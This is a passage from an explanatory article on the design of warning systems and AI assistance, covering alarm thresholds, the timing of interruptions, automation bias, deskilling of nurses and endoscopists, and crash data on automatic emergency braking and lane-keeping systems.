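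Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the alarm and the operator together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors, which in turn depends on workload.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. The detector described at the start flags 90 dangers and 990 safe situations, and a stricter setting would flag 70 dangers and 198 safe situations. Each danger dealt with scores 49 points, and each false alarm that someone investigates subtracts 1. The operator judges every checked warning correctly but has time to check at most 540, picked at random.

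| Setting | Warnings | Score if every warning gets a response | Score with the busy operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,080 | 3,420 | 1,710 |
| Strict | 268 | 3,232 | 3,232 |

The alarm does better at the lenient setting on its own, but much better at the strict one when an operator has to check its warnings. At the lenient setting, the operator gets through only half of the warnings and so finds 45 dangers instead of 90.

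A person and a warning system can also perform best together when the system warns more readily. Wickens and Colcombe compared an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms against one with four false alarms for every miss. Pilots with the second alert distinguished conflicts from harmless passes far more accurately and did better on the tracking task. A different group of twelve pilots used each alert, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the gain. They cautioned against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

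Even a well-chosen setting may not add much. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person can gain from an alarm that is either on or off. They measured how well the person and the alarm each tell danger from safety by their sensitivity, d′, which is 0 for a detector that can't tell them apart and rises as it improves. A person and an alarm that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. The same person can reach about 1.08 with an alarm whose sensitivity is 0.5, barely better than the person alone, and about 2.06 with one whose sensitivity is 2, barely better than the alarm alone.

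These are upper limits because they assume that the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight, needing less evidence of danger after a warning and more after silence. Someone who gives a poor alarm too much weight can do worse than with no alarm. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors have independent information. In fog, a driver and a camera both see badly, so the camera adds least when the driver most needs help. Fog doesn't affect satellite positioning, so a device that uses it to detect lane drift might complement the driver better than a more accurate camera would.

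### Showing how likely the danger is

A person can't tell from an on-off alarm how strong the evidence is. The alarm sounds the same whether danger is just likely enough to cross the threshold or almost certain. In Meyer and Kuchar's example of two equal detectors, a person who received the alarm's full measurement could reach a sensitivity of about 1.41, compared with 1.3 with an on-off alarm.

A graded warning, or likelihood alarm, restores some of this information by using two or more thresholds. It might show amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. A collision warning that grows louder as the cars get closer conveys how much time is left rather than how likely the danger is.

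Evidence on whether graded alarms help is mixed. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey cite earlier research in which people did better with three-stage alarms than with low-threshold on-off alarms, because responding differently to each stage helped them tell true alerts from false ones. The researchers compared a four-stage alarm with the simpler designs to see whether a fourth stage would help further or lead people to treat the alarm as if it had only two stages.

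Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a three-level alert. It signaled uncertain cases with a voice saying "traffic traffic" or with amber on the display, and likely conflicts with "conflict conflict" or red. In their first experiment, the pilots' tracking was slightly worse with the three-level alert than with the on-off version.

The way they divided the cases may help explain this. In the first experiment, 78% of the on-off alerts were warranted. With three levels, 81% of the top-level alerts were, so separating out the doubtful cases made the top level only slightly more reliable than the on-off alerts. About half of the middle-level (amber) alerts were warranted, but more than half of all the aircraft were on conflicting courses anyway, so a pilot who saw amber learned little about whether to worry and still had to look. Grading should help more where the levels correspond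 to very different probabilities.

### Early or late

A system can often get better evidence by waiting. Wickens and Colcombe contrast emergency collision alarms in cockpits, which predict only a short time ahead, with the traffic display they studied, which was meant to help pilots plan and so had to predict where aircraft would be much later. Longer predictions are less certain, so the alerts based on them are less reliable.

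In the condition for a useful warning, waiting moves p closer to 0 or 1 but lowers c, because less time remains to respond. It may also lower m, since the person has longer to notice the danger unaided.

Suppose a system identifies 100 situations that might lead to a collision, and 5 of them will. These numbers are again invented, and they assume that nobody notices the danger unaided. If the system warns immediately in all 100, people respond in time to 90% of the real dangers. If it waits a few seconds, it can rule out 80 of the safe situations and warn in only 20, but people respond in time to 70% of the real dangers. With k at 1 and L at 50, warning early gains 4.5 × 50 − 100 = 125, and waiting gains 3.5 × 50 − 20 = 155. If L is 100, warning early gains 350 and waiting gains 330. The two options break even when L is 80, and above that, warning early is better despite the extra false alarms.

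The example also shows that the simple threshold can favour warning too early. The probability of danger at the start is 5%, and the threshold for an immediate warning is about 2.2% when L is 50, so the rule favours warning at once even though waiting is better. The rule compares warning now only with never warning, and a system that can warn later has to consider that option too.

### Waiting for a pause

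Many useful messages are not urgent. A program that spots an error in a spreadsheet can mention it now or in two minutes, and the better moment depends mainly on k.

Horvitz's group recorded how long LookOut users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. LookOut could also learn an individual user's pattern. Later researchers, whose work *Jarvis* (2026) summarises briefly, built models that predict when people can be interrupted and hold notifications until then. *Jarvis* concerns an assistant that speaks up in meetings, where an interruption also takes up time in which somebody else could have been talking.

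What a person is doing when a message arrives can matter as much as the message's content. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes interviews with 24 software developers, who found the same code suggestion helpful at a natural pause and disruptive while they were writing. Interviews show what people remember disliking, which may differ from what slowed them down.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested whether language models can pick good moments to interject. They had 89 people hold 35 group chats about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped. For each one, they marked the best point in the chat and the range of points they would have accepted. They often disagreed about the best point, but for 77% of the messages there was at least one point that everyone accepted.

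When 15 models could read a whole conversation before placing a message, 57.8% of their placements matched a point that at least one person considered best, but only 19.0% did when the models had to decide turn by turn. In the turn-by-turn test, 46.4% of placements came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and 1.0% came after everyone's had ended. Where the models' reasoning was visible, about 93% of their justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance to the current turn, and hardly any addressed whether a later moment might be better.

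The design of the live test partly explains the early placements. A model chooses at each turn whether to speak but can speak only once, so a single hasty decision settles the result. People who had not been in the chats did only somewhat better at the same task, with 23.7% of their placements at a best point and 39.7% too early. The messages were also helpful facts rather than warnings, and speaking too early about hotel prices does less harm than speaking too late about a collision.

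Limiting how much a system can interrupt is one way to make it take later moments into account. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) evaluates AI agents that have a limited budget of the user's attention for a whole task. Under such a budget, each interruption annoys the user and also uses up attention that the agent may need later for something more important. A budget suits questions about preferences better than warnings of danger, because a system that has used up its budget would have to stay silent about the next hazard.

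### Learning when to alert

The quantities m and c are hard to specify in advance, so some researchers train systems to estimate when speaking up will help. In this literature, "defer" often means handing a case the model is unsure about to a person, rather than postponing a message. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) distinguishes work on this kind of deferral from settings in which a person makes every decision and the AI only assists. In AI-over-the-loop, the person already has every case, so the system has nothing to hand over and decides only whether to speak.

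Noti and Chen (2022) trained a policy of this kind in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to break the terms of pretrial release. A risk algorithm made its own estimate, and the policy decided whether to show it. The policy had learned from 6,250 earlier human predictions to recognise cases in which the algorithm's estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's.

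In an experiment with 1,096 participants, the policy showed the advice in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74.1% of the time. Participants who received this selective advice averaged 0.781 on a score where 1 is perfect and large errors count most heavily, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the advice after making their own estimate and 0.719 for those who never saw it. A policy that always correctly identified when the algorithm was more accurate reached 0.825, so better timing could still raise scores considerably.

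The false positive rate was lower with selective advice than with constant advice (23% against 38%), but the false negative rate was higher (51% against 42%). The score penalizes a given error equally in either direction. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a policy trained on that score could be the wrong one.

The participants also made an estimate before the policy chose whether to speak, so the system had a record of what they thought. A driver doesn't announce whether they have seen the cyclist, so a car has to infer it, perhaps from where the driver is looking, and will sometimes be wrong.

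Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied a different division of labour, in which the robot does the task and alerts its human supervisor when it needs help. A four-legged robot explored an outdoor site while the supervisor, besides helping it, checked the objects it had detected. One version of the alert system used fixed rules, such as raising an alert if the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. The other had learned from simulated missions to take account of how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

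Each of the 20 participants tried both versions and a session with no alerts. The learned policy gave an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rules. The robot covered more ground under the learned policy, 678 square metres against 596, and participants reported a lower workload. But they did not rate its alerts as significantly more useful, and they did not trust the robot more. The sample was small, and most participants were novices.

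Fixed rules are easy to check, since anyone can read the four-centimetre rule and predict when the alert will sound. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found nine systems that learn when to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. It describes rules as easy to inspect but brittle when conditions change, and notes that almost none of the work addresses what a learned policy should be allowed to do.

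Learned policies also need data that ordinary use doesn't provide. If a system warns a driver and the driver steers back, the record doesn't show whether the driver would have done so anyway. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of human help in a simulator by replaying 40 situations with and without it, and found that help added an average of 7.7 square metres of exploration. A carmaker can't replay a drift on a real road, so to learn what its warnings change, it would have to withhold some at random or compare drivers who have the system with similar drivers who don't.

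## Why do people ignore some warnings and depend on others?

A warning system affects people when it is silent as well as when it warns. A driver may steer back into the lane when the steering wheel vibrates, but may also start to watch the lane markings less closely after an hour without a vibration. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use alarms, described these as separate responses in articles published in 2001 and 2004. Compliance means responding as a warning calls for, and reliance means treating the system's silence as a sign that all is well. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, describes reliance as refraining from action as long as no alert comes.

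Both terms describe people's behaviour rather than their feelings about the machine. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours them because trust is hard to measure objectively. A driver who ignores a warning vibration may distrust the system, or may have already seen the lane marking.

People who get a warning need to know how often such warnings are warranted (their positive predictive value), which false alarms lower. When there is no warning, they need to know how often silence means safety, which misses lower. One would therefore expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

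### Alerts that err in one direction

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a drifting target with a joystick and, at the same time, pressed a key whenever a gauge left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine two indicators and compare the result with limits that changed every 30 seconds. The gauge left its permitted range in half of the 80 scored trials.

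One group of students had no help. The other three groups heard a synthesised voice announce failures. The voice made no errors for one group, gave many false alarms for another and missed many failures for the third. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
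|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct alerts** | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| **False alarms** | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| **Missed failures** | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| **Students' sensitivity (d′)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| **Average response time** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. Students whose aid often missed failures stopped relying on it. They caught 95% of the failures it missed, but their tracking suffered because they had to keep looking at the gauge. Their compliance did not change, and when the voice announced a failure, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds).

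False alarms damaged both responses. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. Their average tracking error before any alert had sounded was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. This aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they apparently kept looking at it. They detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students who had no aid.

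Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. First, the frequent alerts may themselves have been distracting. Second, false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude from them that the aid is bad at everything. Third, people may check the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert quickly. Checking in advance would have been sensible here, since the voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them. However, responses were slower, and this habit should have made them faster.

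Dixon and Wickens had seen signs of the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an alert. More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both responses, though the measures were not sensitive enough to confirm this. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports supporting evidence from eye tracking, which showed that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

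False alarms are not always worse than misses. Student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit display experiment did better when the alert leaned towards false alarms. But about 70% of their alerts were warranted, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment, and the tasks differed. The gauge experiment also had only about eight students in each group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

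### Crying wolf, or a sensible response?

People often explain ignored alarms with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which nobody comes when the danger is real because the earlier alarms were false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* gives the usual explanation for drivers, that a false alert makes the system less credible and drivers less likely to comply with the next one.

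Evidence from driving simulators is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some studies in which people complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance was similar despite different false alarm rates. In the paper's first experiment, the warning system missed some hazards. In the second, it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable.

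A competing explanation is that people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. If 70% of alarms are warranted, people respond to about 70% of them. Some of the simulator studies fit this explanation, since performance rose and fell with the system's reliability. Whether responding this way is rational depends on whether people can check the alarm before acting.

Suppose people can't check whether an alarm is real, 70% of alarms are real, and a needless response is as bad as a missed danger. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% of alarms is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching the response rate to the alarm's accuracy is therefore a mistake when people can't check. If a missed danger is far worse than a needless response, the case for responding to every alarm is even stronger.

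But if people can check whether alarms are real, someone who checks every alarm and acts only on the 70% that are real has the same response rate as someone who guesses, and makes no mistakes. Researchers therefore can't tell from the response rate alone whether people are guessing or checking. They need to know which alarms people acted on.

The students in the gauge experiment acted on 93% of the correct alerts and 35% of the false ones. Overall, they acted on about two thirds of the alerts, although 56% were correct. Most of the time they checked, which delayed them by more than a second on each correct alert. A second matters little to someone reviewing a spreadsheet, but a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres in that time.

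Checking also takes effort. If only one alarm in 500 is real and a check takes a minute, people spend more than eight hours checking for each real danger they find. Ignoring the alarm can be reasonable if the danger is minor, and it may even protect people when the system misses a danger. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a study in which drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Ignoring the system also meant losing any benefit from its correct warnings.

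### Missing what the system misses

People can depend too much on a system that is nearly always right. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored events for them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the computer failed to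 announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the computer missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Overlooking a problem because the system gave no warning of it is called an omission error. Students with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them.

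In the NASA report, students with the computer responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, although the published abstract says that participants without automation did better. Students with the computer responded correctly to about 11 more events where it was right, but about two fewer where it was silent and four fewer where it was wrong. The computer therefore helped overall if every event mattered equally, but did more harm than good if each event it failed to announce mattered more than about three times as much as the others.

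The students thought the computer was fallible, and on average guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. Skitka compared this with social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. The students did not seem to put the spared effort into tracking, since the two groups tracked about equally well.

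Students in the gauge experiment, by contrast, caught nearly all of their aid's misses. That aid missed four failures out of five, the researchers had told the students to expect this, and the screen showed them every mistake. In Skitka's experiment, misses were rare, and a gauge that a student overlooked returned to a safe reading after ten seconds. The experiments differed in several other ways, but people probably watch less closely as a system improves, because they have less reason to look and fewer chances to learn what they are missing.

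### Why a system that only warns is exposed

A person and a warning system can catch fewer of each other's misses than designers may expect. If the system misses 6% of events, a person working alone misses 3%, and these misses are unrelated, both should miss the same event only 0.18% of the time (0.06 × 0.03). But people using Skitka's computer missed 41% of the events it did not announce. At that rate, both miss about 2.5% of events (0.06 × 0.41), which is nearly 14 times the expected rate and not much below the 3% for a person alone.

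This calculation assumes that people respond correctly to every warning, which is too optimistic for a system that can only warn. A driver who was looking elsewhere first has to find out what is wrong, and so takes longer to respond. Reliance therefore affects what happens when the system detects a hazard, as well as when it misses one.

A driver who still does all the driving may have left part of the watching to the machine, without anyone having decided on that division. The driver's formal role can hide this because it has not changed. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computerised decision support.

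Some systems display an explicit all-clear instead of staying silent when they find nothing. *The message matters* reports experiments in which people searched images for cancers while a computer displayed "Recall" (call the patient back) or "No Recall". They missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall". Unlike silence, such a message shows that the system has examined the image, but it also gives people a reason to stop searching.

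### Nurses who looked and were still misled

AI can also mislead people who keep looking at the evidence. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied how nurses used an AI early-warning tool (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article for the website AI Frontiers, they explain that 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10.

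The participants saw some cases without AI and others with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations on the patient's vital signs, or both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patients who had emergencies from those who did not.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean participants were equally concerned about patients who were in danger and patients who were not, so a fall of 120% means they were more concerned about the patients who were not. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

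The misleading predictions made nurses do worse on cases they handled easily on their own. Nurses did not reliably recognise when the algorithm was wrong, so they did not consistently overrule it where they were strong and follow it where they were weak. Morey and colleagues suggest that the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patient, rather than that the nurses were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If so, telling people to look at the evidence won't be enough, because these nurses had the vital signs in front of them.

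The figures come from the best and worst predictions, so they don't show how the tool would perform on an average night. By these figures, it takes nearly two very accurate predictions to make up for one very misleading one, a ratio a good algorithm could easily achieve. But hospitals would not weigh the errors equally, since a patient can die if staff miss an emergency. Also, most participants were students, and they were reviewing old records instead of seeing patients they could examine.

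### Polyp detection and the loss of skill

These experiments lasted a few hours at most, but doctors may use a warning system for years. Some of the best evidence on longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Detection software automatically marks suspicious tissue on the screen. The endoscopist decides whether the mark is worth attention and removes the growth if necessary.

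The standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI software raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

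The gain in health may be smaller. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the software mainly helps doctors find very small polyps, and no long-term studies have shown whether this reduces deaths from cancer. Doctors using it also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may lead to more procedures and anxiety without preventing any cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who are used to the software work without it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 in a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists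 were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this six-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the size of the loss is quite uncertain. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

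This differs from an omission error because the doctors knew the software was off, so they had no reason to take the absence of marks as reassurance. If the AI caused the fall, using it had changed how well or how hard they searched, even when it was off.

It is less certain that the AI caused the fall in the detection rate. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against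 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In one of several replies the journal printed, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may focus less on that and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They compare this with using calculators and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

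In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about how doctors search. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when the software was on, and infer that doctors may wait for its marks instead of searching systematically. This would be reliance in Meyer's sense, and it could become a habit that persists when the software is off.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials. They also point out that many observational studies have found no benefit from the software, and that lost skill could make the software look too good in randomised trials. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients and now find them in 30% with the software but only 22% without it. A trial would show a gain of eight points, but only two of those points would be an improvement on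 the doctors' original rate.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

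| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved with the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

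This weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is still possible. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, in one case only 14.

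The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than five millimetres, while the software mainly helps with very small ones. If doctors became worse only at finding tiny polyps, the Polish study could detect the decline but the Norwegian one could not. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

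The software might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that Polish trainees who had learned with it later performed better than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

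### What has reduced these errors

Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms, which should restore compliance, but it usually also causes more misses. In the gauge experiment, the aid that gave eight alerts did less harm than the one that gave 72, but it missed so many failures that students who had it did no better overall than students without an aid. Cutting alerts works best when the detector improves or when the system can identify which warnings the person doesn't need. The learned policy that Jiang and colleagues tested on a robot reduced both alerts and workload.

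Graded alerts had mixed results in the experiments with three-stage alarms and cockpit displays. In the cancer search experiments in *The message matters*, softening the message from "present" to "likely" made no significant difference to how many cancers people missed.

Changing the way people use the aid looks more promising. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested a mode in which people searched first, then used the computer's marks to confirm their search. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared automatically, without raising more false alarms. They also missed fewer than people using an interactive mode (21% against 32%), though the two modes were tested in separate experiments. Searching first suits a still image but would not suit driving, because a driver can't finish searching the road before the warning comes.

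Training helps with some errors but may not help with omissions. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task, either alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify every instruction from the computer, and some learned how to avoid omission errors and commission errors, which are cases of following a wrong instruction or warning. Those who learned about the errors made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 under the usual instructions. Telling students to verify did not significantly reduce commission errors.

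None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each message did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member. The reminder couldn't prevent omission errors because they occur when there is no message to attach it to. This may also explain why the training reduced only commission errors, since a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to check, while catching an omission requires them to keep checking all the time. The students were told about misses in advance but did not practise catching them, so the experiment did not test whether practice would help more.

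Holding people responsible has not been a simple solution either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in flights with opportunities for both kinds of error and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the study had made them accountable. They may have been more careful people to begin with, in which case an employer could not produce the same result with a new policy.

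Two letters, one by van de Sande and colleagues and one by Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommend regular colonoscopy sessions with the AI switched off so that doctors keep using their own detection skills. Neither letter reports a trial of this. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days still fell, so occasional AI-free days may not be enough without feedback or deliberate practice. Patients examined on those days would also lose any benefit the software provides. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that simulation could provide some of the practice instead.

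## When is a warning enough, and when should the machine act?

When a machine that can operate the controls detects a possible danger, it can stay silent, warn the person, or act. A warning is useful if the expected loss it averts (p × m × c × L) is greater than the loss from interrupting the person (k), but this condition compares warning only with staying silent, not with acting.

An intervention doesn't depend on the person's response, so c, the chance that a warned person responds in time, drops out. Let s be the chance that an intervention succeeds, and let F be the harm of a needless one, such as an emergency stop on a clear motorway. Then:

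Value of warning = p × m × c × L − k

Value of intervening = p × m × s × L − (1 − p) × F

Suppose the probability of danger is 20%, the driver fails to notice danger half the time, and 60% of warnings get a timely response. A crash does 100 units of harm and an interruption does 1. The net benefit of a warning is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 1 = 5. An intervention that succeeds 95% of the time prevents an expected 9.5 units of harm, but it is needless in the 80% of cases without danger. If each needless intervention does F units of harm, the net benefit is 9.5 − 0.8F. Warning is therefore better when F exceeds about 5.6, or 5.6% of the harm of a crash, even though the intervention is much more likely to prevent the crash.

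These formulas simplify a lot. They treat every needless intervention as equally harmful, though a tug on the steering wheel does less harm than a sudden stop. They also treat intervening as harmless when the driver has already noticed the danger, but the driver and the car could get in each other's way if both start to steer. And they leave out longer-term effects, such as drivers watching the road less or switching the system off.

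Perhaps the most important simplification is that the machine chooses between warning and intervening at a single moment. An intervention can start later than a warning because nobody needs time to react to it, and the machine can use the extra time to gather evidence.

Suppose that 20 of 100 situations like the one above are dangerous, and the driver notices ten of those unaided. By waiting, the machine can rule out 70 of the 80 safe situations and detect that the driver is handling the ten noticed dangers. But a late intervention succeeds only 70% of the time, because there is less room to stop. The table gives the total value of four policies for three values of F.

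| Policy | F = 1 | F = 10 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at once | 500 | 500 | **500** |
| Act at once | **870** | 150 | −2,250 |
| Wait, then act | 690 | 600 | 300 |
| Warn at once, then act if the driver hasn't responded | 770 | **680** | 380 |

The machine should act at once when needless interventions are almost harmless, and should only warn when they are very harmful. In between, it should warn first and intervene only if necessary.

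### Braking and beeping

Cars provide a test of these ideas because carmakers sell both systems that warn the driver and systems that act in the same situation. Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead, while automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes.

American carmakers and regulators pool data on crash-avoidance systems through a partnership called PARTS. Its 2022 study found 16% fewer front-to-rear crashes for vehicles with forward-collision warning alone and 49% fewer for vehicles with both the warning and automatic emergency braking (*Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, 2024).

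Out of every 100 such crashes among cars with neither system, the warning would therefore prevent 16, and adding AEB would prevent another 33 of the remaining 84. In all 100, the driver had failed to avoid the danger unaided. The 16% depends both on how often the system was on and detected the danger and on how often the driver then responded well enough, in time. A 60% rate of timely responses may therefore be optimistic for rear-end crashes, unless the systems often failed to warn at all.

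The newest figures come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which links equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015–2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. The systems seem to be improving, since the overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

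This study can't separate the effect of braking from the effect of warning, because every vehicle with AEB also had forward collision warning and few newer models had the warning alone. The 2022 figures are still the partnership's direct comparison of the two, and they cover older cars.

The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much cars were on the road from how often they were hit from behind. If cars without AEB hit another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they were hit, and cars with AEB did so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction would be 49%. They then adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit, and subtracted a correction for newer models, which tend to crash less anyway.

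Some differences between cars probably remain, because nobody assigned AEB at random and people who buy cars with more safety equipment may drive differently. The data show whether a car left the factory with a system, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. Carmakers helped to direct the research and have an interest in the results, although MITRE, a non-profit, did the analysis.

Automatic braking is not always so effective. In the same study, systems designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant injury crashes by only 8.5% (3.6% to 13.2%). PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) also found that automatic emergency braking was less effective in heavier vehicles, with about a 4% difference in front-to-rear crashes for every thousand pounds of vehicle weight.

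A warning can help even when it comes too late to prevent a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* looked at trucks that had rear-ended another vehicle despite having a collision warning or automatic braking system. Trucks with either system lost more than half their speed between the warning or automatic braking and the impact. Truck drivers are professionals, so ordinary drivers might not respond as well to a warning.

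### Why steering has helped less than braking

The same comparison is much less clear for lane systems. The 2025 injury study compared cars with lane departure warning alone to cars that could also steer back into the lane, and to cars that could keep themselves centred as well. The table gives the reduction in single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Equipment | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
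|---|---|---|
| **Warning only** | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| **Warning and lane keeping** | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) |
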